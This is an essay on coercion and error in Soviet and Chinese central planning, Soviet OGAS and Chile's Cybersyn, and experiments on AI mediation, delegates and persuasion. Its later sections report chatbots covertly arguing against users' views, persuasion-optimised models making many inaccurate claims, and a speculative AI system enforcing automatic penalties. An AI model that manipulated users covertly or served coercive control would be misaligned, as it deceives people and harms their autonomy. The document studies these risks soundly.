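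Soviet targets came out of bargaining. Ministries proposed easy targets to Gosplan while setting harder ones for their own factories, and withheld figures on grounds of national security. Factories asked for far more materials than they needed. One official found in the records that factories had received 40% of the supplies they asked for but produced 102% of their target. The year before, they had also received 40% and had produced 103%.

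Officials who couldn't check such requests usually set a factory's target slightly above its previous output. This practice, known as planning "from the achieved level", penalised success. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and has a target of 100. If it makes 120, next year's target might be 125, which it can't reach. If it makes 102, the manager meets this year's target and can expect to meet the next one, but the planners never learn that the factory could have made 120.

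The same practice preserved early mistakes. When Soviet factories began making motor vehicles in quantity, the authorities allocated them more or less arbitrarily. They filled 15% of orders in 1932 and almost 90% by early 1937, partly because production had grown and partly because customers had learned to ask for only slightly more than they got the year before.

Soviet factory reports could be false even when the figures added up. Most factories made many different products, so their targets were set in roubles. A manager could therefore meet a target by charging more instead of producing more. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan.

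Soviet managers also kept production going by trading with each other illegally, sometimes for as little as a suitcase of cigarettes. The leadership tolerated much of this because the plan would have failed without it.

### What Stalin's leadership optimised

Gregory and Harrison infer from the leadership's decisions that Stalin tried to maximise the economy's surplus (output minus consumption) and invest most of it. By contrast, economists who debated socialist planning generally imagined a board that wanted to increase people's welfare. The Politburo, the party's top committee, consistently set three figures in the 1930s: the investment budget, the amount of grain to collect, and foreign exchange. Between 1928 and 1937, output doubled and investment quadrupled.

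Yet the Politburo also spent much of its time on supplies for workers, and Stalin personally sent consumer goods to cities where productivity was falling. To see why he might do both, suppose a worker who gets 10 loaves a day works as hard as possible and produces goods worth 20 loaves, leaving a surplus of 10. On 7 loaves, the worker slows down slightly and produces 18, so the surplus rises to 11. On 5 loaves, the worker turns up late and hungry and produces 12, so the surplus falls to 7. A ruler who wants the largest surplus will pay about 7 loaves and watch for signs that this is too little.

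Stalin watched workers through secret-police informants, who reported on strikes, complaints and factory graffiti. The Politburo cut planned investment in 1933 and 1937, which Gregory and Harrison attribute partly to fear of pushing workers too far.

A planner can therefore measure people's contentment carefully without valuing it, so tracking satisfaction would not alone show that an AI planner was serving citizens. A better test would be whether it gave people less once they were comfortably satisfied, as a planner that wanted only a surplus would.

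This account of Stalin's aims is a reconstruction, and besides seeking a surplus, he had to keep powerful subordinates loyal. One study of requests for vehicles from the leadership's reserve in 1932 and 1933 found that a political patron's support helped predict who got them, while economic need did not.

### The 1940 labour decree

If threats could make the worker in the example produce 18 loaves' worth of goods on five loaves a day, the surplus would rise from 11 loaves to 13. Stalin tried to force more out of people mainly through collective farms, labour camps, and criminal penalties for ordinary employees.

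A Soviet decree of 26 June 1940 made it a crime to be absent from work for 20 minutes without permission or to idle on the job. Offenders could be made to work for up to six months at 25% less pay. Anyone who quit without permission faced two to four months in prison, and managers who failed to report offenders could be prosecuted too. Judges were reluctant to convict people for lateness, so Stalin personally intervened to make them convict.

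Between 1940 and mid-1955, Soviet courts and tribunals passed 35.8 million criminal sentences in a country of about 100 million adults, although some people received more than one. Most of the sentences were for workplace offences or theft of state property. The courts and tribunals sent 15.1 million people to prison and a quarter of a million to their deaths. Democracies also took powers to direct key workers during the war, but Gregory and Harrison calculate that the Soviet Union imprisoned people at least five times as often as the United States did in the late 1950s.

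Even so, the threats worked badly. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes punishment less likely. If S is the length of the sentence, d the chance that an offender is convicted and f the chance that an innocent person is, the extra punishment that an offender can expect is:

S × (d − f)

In 1947, eight Soviet ministries recorded nearly a third of a million illegal departures from work, but courts convicted fewer than 55,000 people, or about 16%. Courts also convicted many innocent people, since a bus that broke down could make dozens of passengers late for work. Nobody knows how often this happened, but suppose a worker who obeyed the rules had a 10% chance of conviction anyway. With a 90-day sentence, breaking the rules would add only 5.4 days (90 × (0.16 − 0.10)) to the worker's expected time in prison.

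Many offenders escaped punishment because others protected them. Managers who needed workers' goodwill under-reported lateness, and village police and courts sheltered young people who had run away from factories. The leadership responded by setting arrest quotas, which probably led to more false convictions and so weakened the threat of punishment further.

The Soviet labor camps also disappointed the officials who ran them. Prisoners produced much less than free workers, and by 1950 the camps needed one guard for every ten inmates. When Stalin died in 1953, the camps held about 2.5 million people. Within three months, his security chief Lavrenty Beria had released 1.5 million prisoners, following a plan that officials had drawn up five years earlier.

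Gregory and Harrison conclude that the Soviet leadership reduced coercion because it didn't work, not because kinder people had taken over. Their earlier draft paper, *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (2004), suggests that the economy performed better after Stalin's heirs eased the pressure on workers. The comparison is hard to interpret because the country was also recovering from the war.

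### Grain quotas and the Soviet famine

Soviet planners took grain from the countryside to feed the cities and to pay for imported machinery. About seven million people died in the famine of 1932–33, about 40% of them in Ukraine. In 2005 Gregory and Harrison agreed with historians who blamed the famine on excessive grain collections, bad weather and planning errors, and rejected the idea that Stalin had created it deliberately.

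Later research makes the famine harder to explain as an error. For *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (2024), Markevich, Naumenko and Qian assembled provincial records of deaths, harvests and grain collections for Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They found that Ukraine had grown enough in 1932 to feed itself. Among provinces with similar harvests, the government took more grain from those with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. The pattern also held for Ukrainians living outside Ukraine.

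No records gave deaths by ethnicity, so the evidence comes from comparing places with different ethnic makeups. One estimate is that deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups. Bias against Ukrainians in the planned collections accounts for about half of the effect. The targets published in 1928 already showed this bias, before the famine or mass collectivisation had begun.

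A miscalculation about weather or yields would not by itself single out one ethnic group. Markevich and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the government repressed Ukrainians to control agriculture, because they were the largest group on the best farmland and strongly resisted collectivisation. The planning system let the government act on that hostility through ordinary-looking quotas.

### The Great Leap Forward

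In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state had collected its grain in 1959, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the minimum needed to prevent mass deaths at 804, so people must have starved in some places while other places had plenty.

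Records from 19 provinces show that death rates during China's Great Famine were higher where farms produced more food per person, the opposite of what economists expect in a market economy. The pattern held only in the famine years, and data on 511 counties showed a similar one.

Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance using old harvest figures, and took a larger share from productive regions. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20%, to 200 and 136. To give all three the same amount on average, the planners take 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year.

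| | Harvest in a bad year | Quota | Food left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| Region B | 136 | 29 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | about 134, from the quotas |

The most productive region goes hungry although the country has 336 tonnes and needs only 300. If the planners could adjust the quotas after the harvest, they could give each place 112 tonnes. Even with a fixed quota, taking 86 tonnes from A instead of 106 would keep all three above 100 tonnes.

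Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas explain between 32% and 43% of the deaths in China's famine. They predicted each province's harvest from its output two years earlier and its recent growth, compared the prediction with the actual harvest, and found that deaths rose where the harvest fell short. They also cite earlier research that attributed about 16% of the deaths to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

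The estimate doesn't fully separate planning from politics, because politics made the quotas more rigid. A 1957 purge had removed many of the statisticians who could have updated the figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of trouble in July 1959, the government did not reduce its collections.

Officials also sent false reports upwards. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that exaggerated their grain output in 1958, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the highest rice yield they claimed rose from the equivalent of 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. Mao and his colleagues began to worry about having too much grain, and Mao proposed planting less. By 1959 the area under grain had fallen from 134 million hectares to 116 million,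 partly because workers had moved into industry. China's net grain exports rose that year to 4.16 million tons, the highest of the decade.

Fan and colleagues tested what the central government knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to give back to peasants. By 1959, provincial officials were giving more back where the famine was worse, but the central government did not adjust its transfers to the famine until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government largely did not.

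The evidence also fits a harsher conclusion, that the government knew about the hunger but cared more about exports and cities. Such a government would have left its transfers unchanged too. Peng's warning suggests that at least some leaders had heard enough to investigate. Mao had also created much of the ignorance by punishing colleagues who doubted him, and China had no market prices or free press to correct the reports.

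High targets, as well as false reports, did harm. Beijing set each county's grain yield target according to its location. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties across these geographical divisions and found that higher targets led to excessive grain collection and then famine.

Relief finally came in 1961, and deaths fell sharply. The state reduced its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. It still set quotas in much the same way, but the country had no further famine. A planner's mistakes are much less dangerous if the planner leaves people enough to survive them.

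### OGAS, the Soviet network that nobody built

Some Soviet scientists thought computers could replace the bargaining and guesswork. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed a network to manage the whole economy. According to getAbstract, a book-summary service, the army opposed sharing its computers with civilians.

Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, took the idea much further. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would have linked tens of thousands of computer centres and managed the flow of information between factories, regions and Moscow in real time. In the introduction to *How Not to Network a Nation*, excerpted in e-flux, the historian Benjamin Peters says its mission was to save the entire command economy.

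By 1970 the plan was ready for the Politburo, and Glushkov had promises of support from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to the New East Digital Archive. He presented it at the Kremlin on 1 October, as CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* recounts. Peters writes that both supporters were absent and that the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the project. Garbuzov's ministry was competing with the Central Statistical Administration, which stood to gain control of the network. The Politburo refused to fund OGAS in full, and Glushkov spent his last 11 years promoting smaller versions.

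Yee's (2017) review of the book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes Peters blaming institutions much more than technology. Ministries that were supposed to cooperate competed for money and control, so in Peters's phrase, "the socialists behaved like capitalists". Meanwhile, the American government paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and researchers collaborated on it.

Soviet ministries and factories protected themselves by controlling what Moscow knew, and a network that reported every factory's stocks would have taken away that protection. So the people who would have had to build and supply the network had good reasons to obstruct it. A dictatorship will not necessarily adopt a technology just because it would strengthen the centre.

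OGAS might not have improved the plan much, because a manager who wrote false figures on paper could have typed the same figures into a terminal.

### Cybersyn and the truckers' strike

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidential election in 1970 and nationalised many large companies. To help manage them, his government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to organisations. The historian Eden Medina describes their project, Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

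Chile had few computers, so Cybersyn used telex machines, which sent typed messages over a telephone-like network. Factories sent figures such as output and absenteeism to Santiago, where a mainframe program checked them for unusual changes. The program was supposed to alert the factory first, and higher levels only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. Beer hoped this would help the government coordinate industry while leaving managers and workers free to run their own factories. PJ Media (2017) describes the aim as making planning more rational and more democratic.

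The democratic part of the Chilean project remained mostly an aspiration. Medina finds that engineers generally modeled factories by talking to managers and technical staff, with little involvement from workers. The famous operations room was a prototype that the government never used to run the economy.

But the telex network was useful. In October 1972, truck owners who opposed Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Chile relied on trucks to move food and fuel, so the strike threatened to bring down the government. Officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running. This helped them keep essential supplies moving. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, so the network was only part of the reason his government survived the strike.

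Cybersyn shows that an elected government can coordinate industry from the centre without secret police or labour camps. But the truck owners' strike exposed a risk even in a well-intentioned system. The owners were withholding transport to force the government out, and the network made their strike less effective. People who thought Allende was defending an elected government would welcome that, but the same network could have helped a dictator survive a general strike.

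On 11 September 1973 the army under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende, and the new government abandoned Cybersyn. Pinochet's regime sold off much of state industry, and it killed about 3,000 people and tortured many more without the help of Cybersyn or a planned economy.

These two projects suggest that technology and political form are only loosely connected. The Soviet one-party state rejected the larger network, while democratic Chile built a modest one with much less money. But Cybersyn ran too briefly to show what a settled government would have done with it after ten years.

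### Whether planning caused the coercion

In the Soviet Union and China, dictatorship came before comprehensive planning, whereas Hayek expected planning to produce dictatorship. The Bolsheviks had suppressed rival parties by the early 1920s. *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (Gregory, 2003) describes how Stalin won the struggle to succeed Lenin before he and his allies began rapid industrialisation and forced collectivisation in 1929. They had built the command economy by the mid-1930s. China's Communists took power in 1949 and finished collectivising agriculture nearly a decade later. In both countries, one-party rule made comprehensive planning possible because nobody could vote or campaign against it.

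Some of the worst violence also had little to do with planning. The archives contain no substantial evidence that Stalin launched the Great Terror of 1937–38 to solve economic problems. He feared that hidden enemies would help a foreign invader. The terror filled the camps while the officials who ran them were planning for fewer prisoners.

Planning still mattered, because the 1940 decree and the grain quotas both served the leadership's economic aims, and a state that didn't control the farms could not have taken so much of their harvest. Gregory and Harrison think Stalin's rise fits Hayek's prediction that planning leads to a single dictator, partly because the Politburo needed someone to settle its disputes. But they note that some collective leadership returned after Stalin died, even though planning continued, which is puzzling if Hayek was right.

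The years after Stalin's death in 1953 are the nearest thing to an experiment, because the same party ruled and Gosplan continued to plan, but the new leaders released most camp prisoners and repealed the harsh labour laws. The Independent Institute's review of Gregory's book describes the argument of some left-wing scholars that the Soviet system failed because the wrong leader won. The decline in terror gives that argument some support, since it shows how much depended on Stalin. But people still could not form an opposition party or freely emigrate, and in 1962 soldiers shot dead more than 20 people during a protest over food prices and pay in Novocherkassk.

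Pinochet's Chile was a dictatorship without central planning, and China's Communist Party has remained in power since it turned to markets. Postwar democracies nationalised major industries and kept their elections. On this evidence, one-party rule was the main cause of both the planning and the coercion, and planning greatly increased how many people the rulers could harm. This conclusion is only moderately secure, because no democracy has tried to plan its whole economy in peacetime for long enough to test Hayek's claim.

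### Comparison with an AI coordinating system

In the table, F marks a fact and C marks a conjecture or a disputed interpretation. The last column concerns a system that allocates essential goods across a country. Nobody has built one, so every entry in that column is a conjecture.

| | Soviet Union under Stalin | China, 1958–61 | Chile's Cybersyn | National AI coordinating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
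| Objective | The largest surplus for investment, while keeping key subordinates loyal (C) | Very rapid industrial growth (F) | Keeping state industry running under an elected government (F) | Whatever its owners choose, or a proxy for it (C) |
| Source of information | Reports from people answerable for the results (F) | Reports from officials competing to please Mao (F) | Factory figures and messages sent by telex (F) | Meters, payments and private messages as well as reports (C) |
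| Enforcement | Prison, labour camps and control of rations (F) | Compulsory grain collection and communal kitchens (F) | No penalties of its own (F) | Automatic loss of money, services or access (C) |
| Exit | Quitting a job without permission was a crime from 1940 (F) | The state stopped peasants from leaving their collectives (F) | People could change jobs and vote against the government (F) | Easy if alternatives exist, almost impossible if it controls all necessities (C) |
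| Correction of error | Constant intervention from above, with little independent criticism (F) | National relief came only in 1961 (F) | Factories were meant to get the first chance to fix problems (F) | Fast for errors it measures, slow for errors its owners want to hide (C) |
| Need for human cooperation | High, since managers broke rules to fulfil the plan (F) | High, since peasants grew the grain and officials collected it (F) | High, since people ran the factories and sent the figures (F) | Lower as machines replace managers, inspectors and police (C) |

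The most worrying difference is in enforcement. Stalin's threats were weak largely because the state often missed offenders and punished innocent people. In the earlier example, a 90-day sentence added 5.4 days to the prison time an offender could expect. If an AI system caught 95% of offenders and wrongly punished only 1% of everyone else, a sentence of about 5.7 days would have the same effect, because 5.7 × (0.95 − 0.01) is about 5.4. A ruler could then replace prison with small, reliable penalties, such as a few days without wages.

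Small automatic penalties for lateness would be less cruel than Stalin's decree, but people might find them harder to resist. Soviet workers survived the decree partly because a manager could write down a false arrival time, whereas an automatic gate would record the real one. If small penalties worked, the leadership might also never learn, as Stalin's successors did, that coercion on this scale does more harm than good.

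The 95% figure is an assumption, and people would look for ways to mislead the gate as they once misled inspectors. Soviet managers' illegal trades suggest that perfect enforcement could make a bad plan work even worse. A factory that could no longer swap cigarettes for missing parts might have to stop work. Whether the planners then loosened the rules or blamed the factory would depend on who had the power to make them listen.

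Cybersyn alerted a factory to a problem before alerting the factory's superiors. An AI system could do the same for a household or business, and delete the record if they fixed the problem in time. This would preserve some of the protection that sympathetic managers gave Soviet workers. The rule would need legal force, since a government facing a strike would have a strong reason to suspend it.

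## What experiments show about AI mediation, persuasion and dissent

Researchers have tested how people respond when an AI system drafts their group's opinion, speaks for them in a debate or argues with them directly. Most participants were paid volunteers who could stop whenever they liked. AI mediators have helped small groups to agree, and chatbots have shifted opinions noticeably in a single conversation. The results for AI delegates are less encouraging, because the delegates tend to sound alike whoever they represent.

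### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In its developers' reading, he thought people who reasoned together under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system uses two language models, and each question takes a group about 15 minutes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the steps:

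1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election.
4. The group sees the leading drafts and ranks them for real. Each person then privately criticises the winner.
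5. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements. People rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Everyone has an equal vote in the simulated election, but that does not guarantee a compromise. Suppose five residents discuss a drought and the machine drafts three statements. Statement A limits every household to 400 litres a day, B sets the same limit but allows more for large families, and C says only that everyone should use water responsibly. Two residents prefer A, then B, then C. A third, who has a large family, prefers B, then A, then C. The other two oppose limits and prefer C, then B, then A. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the compromise wins. If the third resident had preferred A to B, A would have beaten both B and C by three votes to two.

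People can also try to game the vote. The two residents who want A could write that they like B least. C would then beat B by four to one, while A would still beat C and B would still beat A, forming a circle like the one in the three councillors' votes. Under the Schulze method, which resolves circles by comparing the sizes of the victories, A and C would tie. The two residents might get A, their favourite, or they might lose B, a tolerable compromise, and end up with C, a platitude.

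In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the machine treats what people tell it as honest. They think some participants might learn to manipulate it with repeated use, and they call for research on what a rational cheat would do. The 2024 experiments could not show much about this, because no real decision depended on the outcome.

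### What the 2024 study found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the UK. It is early work, and the machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model its developers now consider dated. A newer model would not necessarily do better, because the specially trained Chinchilla outperformed an ordinary version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The best-known result comes from 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked. People preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the human's in 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this test left out the round of criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a skilled mediator in a real dispute.

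Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the share of people on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

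The results for minorities are mixed. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism, which was more than their share of the group. Yet opinion still tended to move away from the minority, which gained supporters in only 20% to 26% of discussions, while the majority gained them in 29% to 32%.

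This shift towards the majority could be harmless, if the majority had better arguments, or it could mean that people defer to whatever a machine labels as the group's view. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved further towards the majority when more of the statements leaned that way. This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone swayed people, but it doesn't rule out deference.

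They also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups tended to shift in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. A test found no significant link between these shifts and political slant in the statements, although it might have missed a small slant. The assembly left out the expert testimony that normally comes before such discussions, and the machine does not check facts.

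Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole town. The developers warn that using a machine to win endorsement from a very large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. However, objections could disappear at the first stage. If 200 residents oppose a plan and two of them sit at each table, all 100 tables might report support for it. Requiring every table to record its disagreements would prevent this, but would make the final statement longer and messier.

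### Whether a mediator should aim for agreement

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the developers built the machine to produce agreement and then took agreement as evidence that the discussion had worked. By that standard, a discussion in which two people learn exactly why they disagree, but don't reach agreement, counts as a failure.

*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whom it includes. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for proper discussion, not as a target to organise it around. Aiming for consensus can conflict with people's communicative autonomy, which they lose if they cannot challenge how others represent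 them.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine's participants wrote and voted alone and never answered each other. They also had no say over the questions. A language model generated them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. A government using the machine could likewise consult people sincerely on the questions it chose, but never ask about its own power.

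The developers, Tessler and colleagues, defended their goal in 2026 by defining "common ground" more broadly. They say a statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which then becomes the agenda for a vote or negotiation. People may accept a statement as a fair basis for discussion without agreeing with all of it. The machine's output is only a proposal, and participants in the 2024 study said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

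This describes well how people could use such a machine, but its developers trained it to produce statements that people endorse. An honest account of a disagreement is therefore rewarded only if the group prefers it to a pleasant generality. Changing the measure of success would help more than broadening the definition.

Political scientists have one, the Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses to test AI systems. It asks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The index is

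1 − 2 × (average gap between the two figures)

Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2. The gap is 0.4, so they score 0.2. Two opponents whose ratings and rankings both correlate at −0.8 get a perfect score of 1, because their disagreement about policy follows from their disagreement about the reasons.

The index doesn't penalise dissent, but it can't detect suppression, because five frightened people who all give the approved answers also score 1. Flechtner therefore measures separately how varied a group's views are before discussion starts.

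Zaghouani proposes giving people ways to contest what the AI writes. Each participant could challenge three clauses a round, and people with less common views could challenge more. To find out whose contribution shaped a clause, the software would remove one person's text, regenerate the clause and check whether it changed. Every statement would have to include an unresolved conflict and be ratified by the participants. The system has not been tested. Its records could expose dissenters, as an opinion map with names attached could, so the organisers should delete the links between clauses and people once the group has ratified its statement.

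### Delegates that deliberate for people

Even a good mediator takes up people's time. An AI delegate could attend a thousand discussions on someone's behalf, provided it represented them faithfully.

Habermolt is a public website where AI delegates take part in discussions on behalf of their users. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions by itself at intervals the user has set (Low, Duys et al., 2026, *HABERMOLT*). It writes an opinion, ranks the statements other delegates have proposed, and may add one of its own. By May 2026 the site had 159 delegates, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

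Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes about users were more alike than opinions based on fresh interviews about the topic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions written from notes scored 0.745 on average when compared with others in the same discussion, while those based on interviews scored 0.649. This comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews and the people interviewed may have been unusual. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the delegates' opinions more distinctive, and the opinions were just as alike when users ran delegates on software they chose themselves. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the models' default views.

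Users could correct their delegates at any time, but only eight of the 91 who submitted an opinion through the site's own delegates ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site has no way to tell them from users who never looked. Correcting a delegate's notes also doesn't change its earlier opinions. When a delegate proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each other user's ranking and recounts the votes, so the official consensus can change before any other user has seen the statement.

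Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the final statement and concluded that more specific statements tend to be less representative. Their evidence is weak because AI models did the judging. When they asked one model for a specific statement, one AI judge rated it as representing delegates better than a baseline statement in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, while another did so in 87%.

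Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind ran a larger test, reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). They first simulated 5,947 discussions in which delegates for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how much of the final budget matched that person's wishes. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the match was 80%.

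AI delegates had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. These advantages are unrelated to the merits of a person's views. Giving exact figures also helped, and honest figures worked better than exaggerated ones. That is mildly reassuring about strategic misreporting, although it comes from one budget game with simulated people.

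Next, 746 Americans tried three ways of taking part. They rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, having a delegate at 6.9 and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy at 6.1. They generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said themselves, though one participant complained that their delegate was "steamrolled". About 80% were at least moderately worried that people might manipulate such a system.

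These ratings are more favourable than the evidence from Habermolt, but they come from people who judged their delegates during and just after a short exercise, whereas Habermolt's users were usually absent. The people in the experiment also faced only AI personas. Neither study applied a stricter test that Low and colleagues mention, which counts a delegate as faithful if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person there.

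### Whether AI makes opinions more alike

The evidence that AI systems resemble each other is strong. Flechtner analysed 1,980 discussions between groups of five AI agents, using 11 model configurations and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were polite and gave reasons about as well as people do, but their starting views were only about a third as varied as people's. The agents' views moved further apart during deliberation, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Telling agents to play different characters did not reproduce the human pattern. When Anthis and colleagues asked AI delegates to draft policies freely, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the delegates already agreed.

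A government that consulted simulated citizens would therefore hear much less disagreement than exists, and might sincerely believe it had public support. This applies less to the Habermas Machine, since people write the opinions and choose the winning statement themselves.

There is less evidence that AI makes people's own opinions more alike. Flechtner cites research showing that people who write with AI move towards similar language and cultural patterns, but two people can use the same phrases and still vote differently. The Habermas Machine groups did converge in their stated positions, but ordinary deliberation can have the same effect, and the study did not follow people long enough to show whether the convergence lasted. A shift across a whole country towards positions a model was biased towards from the start would be more worrying, but no experiment has tested for that on a national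 scale.

### How well AI persuades

A system that scores better when people agree with it can raise its score by changing their minds, so it matters how well AI can persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o.

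Personal information about the user added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average, so secret psychological profiling seems less important than many people fear. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. A cheaper method worked better on openly available models. At each turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. Both governments and opposition groups could therefore afford to use persuasive AI, unless a government banned every assistant but its own.

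Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive conversations contained many claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. A person can't check 25 claims in a nine-minute chat, so training a system only to persuade would do little to make its claims accurate.

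Later experiments measured actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI had sizable effects on what people did, in tests that included donating a bonus and working at a clicking task to raise money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

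In all these studies the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

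| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden approach failed partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of that group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. If those people were unaffected, the effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

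Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. This argument is convincing for a product that people can close or replace, but a state could remove that protection by requiring people to talk to its assistant before they receive a pension or a permit.

### What changes when people cannot leave

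Participants in these experiments could quit without losing their home, job or benefits. The studies can therefore show how AI affects willing people over minutes or weeks, but years of compulsory use could have different effects.

Volunteers for AI trials are more likely than other people to be comfortable with AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Sceptics might never sign up for a voluntary trial, but a compulsory system would include them. Some might come to like it, while others might give it false answers.

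Fear would change the answers people give an AI mediator. In the 2024 study, the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority views about a quarter more weight than the minority's share of the group (36% for 29%). Suppose half of that minority pretend to agree because an official will read their answers. Only 14.5% of the group would then express disagreement, and the same proportional increase would give their views a weight of 18%, although 29% object. The group might still endorse the final statement enthusiastically, and the machine's data would not show the hidden dissent.

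The effect of compulsory persuasion is harder to predict, because the effect of 0.36 standard deviations came from people who had agreed to take part in a study. People who had to hear the argument every month might be easier to persuade, or they might resent it and stop listening. Even if the assistant changed nobody's mind, people might learn which answers they were expected to give.

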